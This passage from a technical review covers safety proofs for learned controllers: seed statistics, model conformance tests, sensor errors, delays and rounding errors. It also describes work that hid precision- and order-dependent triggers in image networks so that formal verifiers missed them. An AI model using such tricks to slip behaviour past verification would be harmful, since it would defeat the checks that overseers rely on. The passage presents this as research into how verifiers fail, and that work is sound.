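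*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter rule for software that searches for better controllers. The software first measures how much a fixed controller's results vary between seeds, then tests the best candidates on fresh seeds. It accepts an improvement only if it is at least twice that variation and the safety constraint holds for every fresh seed. The rule prevents a good average from hiding an unsafe seed, though five fresh seeds would still leave the 45% limit.

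A report on the safety of a training method should include

- the number of training seeds, which components the researchers retrained for each seed, and how they chose the final policy,
- the number of test runs per seed and, if there is a calibration step, how much the result changes with a new calibration sample,
- the violations for every seed, during training and afterwards, with the worst seed stated separately,
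- the number of seeds that failed the safety requirement, with an exact upper limit for future seeds,
- intervals for average violation rates that treat the seed as the unit,
- and the reward and the filter's intervention rate for the same seeds.

Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the results of every run so that others can recalculate the statistics. For a sound filter, the report should state separately which safety claims follow from the proof and which rest only on the tested seeds. A violation of a proven claim in any seed would show that an assumption of the proof was false or that the software contained an error.

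## What stays unguaranteed on a real machine

A proof about a model applies to a real machine only if the proof's assumptions hold for that machine. The brakes must be at least as strong as the model assumes, the sensors must be accurate within the stated limits, and the computer must run the policy that the verifier analysed. Engineers can test many of these conditions, but the tests cover only the situations they try.

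### Does the model contain the machine?

A model is conformant if it allows for everything the machine can do. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) describes a conformance test for physical robots. Engineers record the robot's response to a series of inputs, compute the model's reachable set for each input, and check that every measurement lies inside the corresponding set.

If a measurement falls outside the range the model allows, engineers can widen the model's uncertainty. Suppose a cart's model assumes a braking rate of exactly 2 metres per second squared, but in 19 test stops from 2 metres per second the cart needs between 0.95 and 1.11 metres. The longest stop corresponds to a rate of 1.8, so a model with a rate of 2 ± 0.2 covers all 19 stops. The verifier must then use the lowest rate, 1.8, and require 1.11 metres of free track instead of 1 metre.

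Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, automate this step for nonlinear models. Engineers specify where errors can enter, such as a motor torque or a sensor reading, and an optimiser finds small error ranges that account for every recording. No finite number of recordings can certify full conformance, so the method instead bounds the share of new runs that the model contains. With n recordings and d error ranges, this share is on average at least

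1 − d/(n + 1)

For the cart, with one range and 19 stops, that is 95%. For a pendulum with five ranges, 500 recordings are enough to show, with confidence above 99.9999%, that the model contains at least 95% of new runs. Raising the share to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

Lützow and colleagues also used measurements from an industrial robot arm. With 200 recordings and seven error ranges, the formula guarantees that the model will reproduce an average of 97% of unseen recordings, and the model reproduced 98%. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because each recording was a window of only five samples, a tenth of a second apart, and the unseen windows came from the same 34 movements as the others. The researchers also smoothed the signals first, so the guarantee does not cover brief jerks that the smoothing removed.

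Short windows also bring back the compounding problem. If each half-second window has an independent 2% chance of departing from the model's predictions, a one-minute movement has a 91% chance of doing so at least once. That need not cause a collision, but the proof no longer applies, and the machine may reach a state where the filter has no safe action.

The properties engineers can prove with a conformant model depend on how strict the conformance test was. In the pendulum experiments, one type of model contained the measured angle at every step in 99% of new runs, yet it could not reproduce a single complete run. Engineers can use such a model to prove that the pendulum never passes a certain angle, but not to prove a rule that links several moments, such as "return to the centre within a second of a push".

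The method approximates curved motion with straight lines, and the error this introduces needs a margin too. On a simulated quadrotor, the sets predicted by the strictest type of model contained about 90% of runs when disturbances were small and 70% when they were 16 times as large. Adding a bound on the approximation error raised this to about 96% of unseen runs, but made the predicted sets up to 30% wider. On the robot arm, this bound grew out of control over several steps because friction changes steeply near zero speed.

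Contact with objects causes similar trouble because it changes the dynamics abruptly. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) used a model that switches between several simple modes of motion, with uncertainty both within each mode and in the switching. They fitted the model to recordings from two robots.

None of these methods covers conditions missing from the recordings. If all 19 test stops took place on a dry floor, the 95% guarantee does not apply to a wet one.

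### Errors in the measured state

Most of the proofs described so far assume the state is known. That assumption can fail, as it did when Kim and colleagues' robot hit obstacles that lay between its laser beams.

If engineers know how large the reading errors can be, they can add a margin, as with the cart's 5-centimetre position error in the first section. If the speed reading can also be off by 0.1 metres per second, a cart with a measured speed of 2 metres per second might really be moving at 2.1 and need 1.10 metres to stop. To cover both errors, the filter must require 1.15 metres.

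A conformance test that relies on the machine's own sensors can miss a constant error in their readings. If the distance sensor always reads 10 centimetres too much, every test stop looks normal, because the cart brakes the same way everywhere on the track. The model passes the test, but the cart can still hit the wall while the display shows 10 centimetres to spare. Engineers need an independent instrument to find this error.

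No fixed margin covers a sensor that stops working. If the position reading freezes for half a second while the machine moves at 2 metres per second, the reading ends up off by a metre. Könighofer and colleagues consider it too optimistic to assume that sensors never fail and too pessimistic to assume that they always do. They recommend giving failures a probability in the model, which turns a hard guarantee into a probabilistic one.

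### Delays and the time between samples

A filter has to finish its calculation before the next command is due. Feng and colleagues' filter needed at most a few milliseconds per step, but Smith and colleagues' drone-racing method took longer on average than the time between commands. A filter that is fast enough on average can still miss a deadline when one calculation takes unusually long. The machine then needs a verified default, such as continuing with the last recovery plan.

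The hardware adds its own delays. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a car brake on a test bench. Its hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds, or about nine sampling steps, to respond to a command. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 3.9 metres in that time.

A braking delay can add more to the cart's stopping distance than the distance covered during the delay, because the cart may also speed up in that time. Suppose its brakes have the same delay, and the filter commands full braking while the cart is accelerating at full power and moving at 2 metres per second. During the delay, the cart covers 0.30 metres and speeds up to 2.28 metres per second, so it needs another 1.30 metres to stop. The total is 1.60 metres, but a filter that ignores the delay would allow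 only 1 metre.

A check at sampled moments can also miss what happens between them. The industrial robot's recordings had one sample every tenth of a second. An arm whose tip can move at 2 metres per second could swing 10 centimetres past a boundary and back between two samples that both lie on the boundary. Engineers can add a margin to allow for this or use a method that encloses the continuous motion, as Feng and colleagues and Kresse and colleagues do.

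### Rounding errors in the network

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, it gives 1. Order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Many network verifiers leave out this rounding and analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers.

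In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such proofs can fail to hold for the software that runs. They used a verifier to prove that no small change to an image alters a network's answer. They darkened images until the verifier could only just complete its proof, then searched for a misclassified image within the supposedly safe range. Across 64 images and five implementations of the network's calculations, they found a counterexample in 82 of 320 cases.

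Several newer verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but they still bound the output of the exact network, not the network as deployed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this difference by hiding sums like the one above inside image-recognition networks, so that each network's behaviour depended on the precision or order of its calculations. One network classified 98.11% of images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed both the precision trigger and the hardest order-based trigger, although none of the tested computing setups activated that last trigger.

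Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also tested three ordinary image-recognition networks, using a certifier that makes no rounding errors. Murray's search found false certificates only for image changes of at most about 0.000002, and none at the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then gave the networks large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic. The networks remained almost as accurate, but the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates.

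Murray's solution is to calculate how far rounding can move the network's output anywhere in the certified region, and to require that much extra margin. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and needs only milliseconds per input. It works only for activation functions that computers can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, and not for tanh, which is common in control policies. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead studies tools that analyse the network's program code. It gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

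For most controllers, rounding is probably a minor risk. An error of 0.00001 in the cart's acceleration shifts its position by 0.005 millimetres after a second, so a margin of one millimetre is plenty. An action filter avoids most of the problem because it checks the number the network actually produced, so only the filter's own calculations need a margin for rounding.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

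A filter protects only against the hazards in its specification and model. Könighofer and colleagues note that engineers often leave out features that seem irrelevant to safety, because a smaller model makes a shield easier to compute. They suggest leaving out temperature for a delivery drone. If cold weather weakens the drone's battery, a shield whose model omits temperature cannot account for this effect.

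In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe a simulated spacecraft that starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must enter the docking region at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The filter has no rule against drifting more than 200 metres away or running out of time, although both also count as failure.

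In one training setup, the filter intervened at nearly every step of the final tests, and none of the 1,000 test runs docked successfully. As with the certified runs that never reached their goal, the safety rule was not enough to complete the task.

Engineers can make the task part of the specification. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a language for rules about real-valued quantities over time. For the spacecraft, such a rule could be

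always (speed ≤ limit) and, within 1,000 steps, eventually (docked)

The logic also provides a score for how clearly a run satisfies or breaks the rule. A formal rule removes ambiguity, but someone still has to think of each hazard.

### Switching the filter off

Engineers may want to remove a filter after training to save computing time, or it may fail during operation. To test what happens then, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 setups, on a pendulum and on docking in two and three dimensions. They used two algorithms, PPO and SAC, and four types of filter. They then tested each policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

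The table shows PPO's results for two-dimensional docking, with a filter that uses a precomputed invariant set and a backup controller. The last column gives the average number of steps per run that broke a speed rule without the filter, followed by the average run length.

| Training setup | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violating steps, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
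| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, learner records corrected action | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The docking rate alone is misleading, as the third row shows. The policies in that row docked almost as often without the filter, but they broke the speed rules in about two-thirds of their steps. They had learned to rely on the filter for safety. Policies trained with a penalty for interventions almost always kept to the rules without the filter.

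Training with a penalty did not always prevent policies from depending on the filter. Removing a different filter, which simulates the backup controller's recovery at each step, cut the docking rate from 92% to 34% for policies trained without a penalty and from 73% to 46% for those trained with one. In three dimensions, the policies trained with a penalty did equally well without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence also varied between seeds, so an engineer has to test each policy.

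Recording the corrected action worked badly for PPO on the pendulum too. Krasowski and colleagues later found that PPO also performed worse with this kind of recording. Every pendulum run with the filter lasted the full 200 steps, while runs without it left the safe range after 65 steps on average.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that penalising violations without a filter was the most effective setup overall. That is an option only in simulation or where violations during training do no harm. If the machine must stay safe while it learns, they recommend a filter with a penalty. The docking results for SAC are less informative, because in the two-dimensional task with the precomputed set, SAC docked in at most 6% of runs under any setup. The designers of the docking task chose the reward with PPO in mind. The study also assumed perfect knowledge of the state and left sensor noise for future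 work.

Later studies also found that policies can depend heavily on their filters, as Yun and colleagues' most accurate quadrotor policy did. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one. With the filter and its penalty both disabled, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. Because they were disabled together, this comparison does not show how much each contributed. In a version with a fixed waiting time, the filter intervened in 80.6% of the pendulum's steps.

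Engineers should treat failure of the filter as a hazard in its own right, unless tests without the filter show that it isn't one. For example, a separate circuit could hand control to the backup controller whenever the filter stops responding.

### A brake before and after a software change

The brake study by Lützow and colleagues shows how a model can pass a hardware test and then fail after a small change. It tested whether a model's predictions contain the behaviour of real hardware, which a safety filter for that hardware would depend on. The study did not involve a learned policy or a safety filter, so it reports no violations or interventions.

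The test bench simulated one front brake of an electric car. The researchers recorded eight stops from 100 kilometres per hour for 1.5 seconds each, all with the same commanded pressure. The stops differed in temperature and in whether the brake was dry, wet or corroded. Models without error ranges needed clearly different parameters for different stops. A single model with error ranges, fitted to six of the recordings, covered all eight.

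The researchers held back two recordings, both from dry brakes, and included the wet and corroded cases in the six used for fitting, so the test does not show how the model would handle an unfamiliar surface. The statistical guarantee is very weak. With six error ranges and six recordings, the formula gives an average coverage of at least 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would require many more recordings, with varied braking commands.

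They then doubled one setting in the software that controls the brake pressure. The brake itself stayed the same, but the pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the next stop the measurements left the range the model had predicted. The software update would have invalidated any safety proof based on the old model.

When the researchers updated the model with this one new recording, the error range grew from 1.30 to 1.71 for the pressure response and from 0.27 to 0.73 for the torque reading. The new model contains the recording because the method fitted it to do so, so this is no evidence about the next stop. Before any new recordings exist, engineers can only widen the ranges by judgement, and Lützow and colleagues state that this provides no statistical guarantee.
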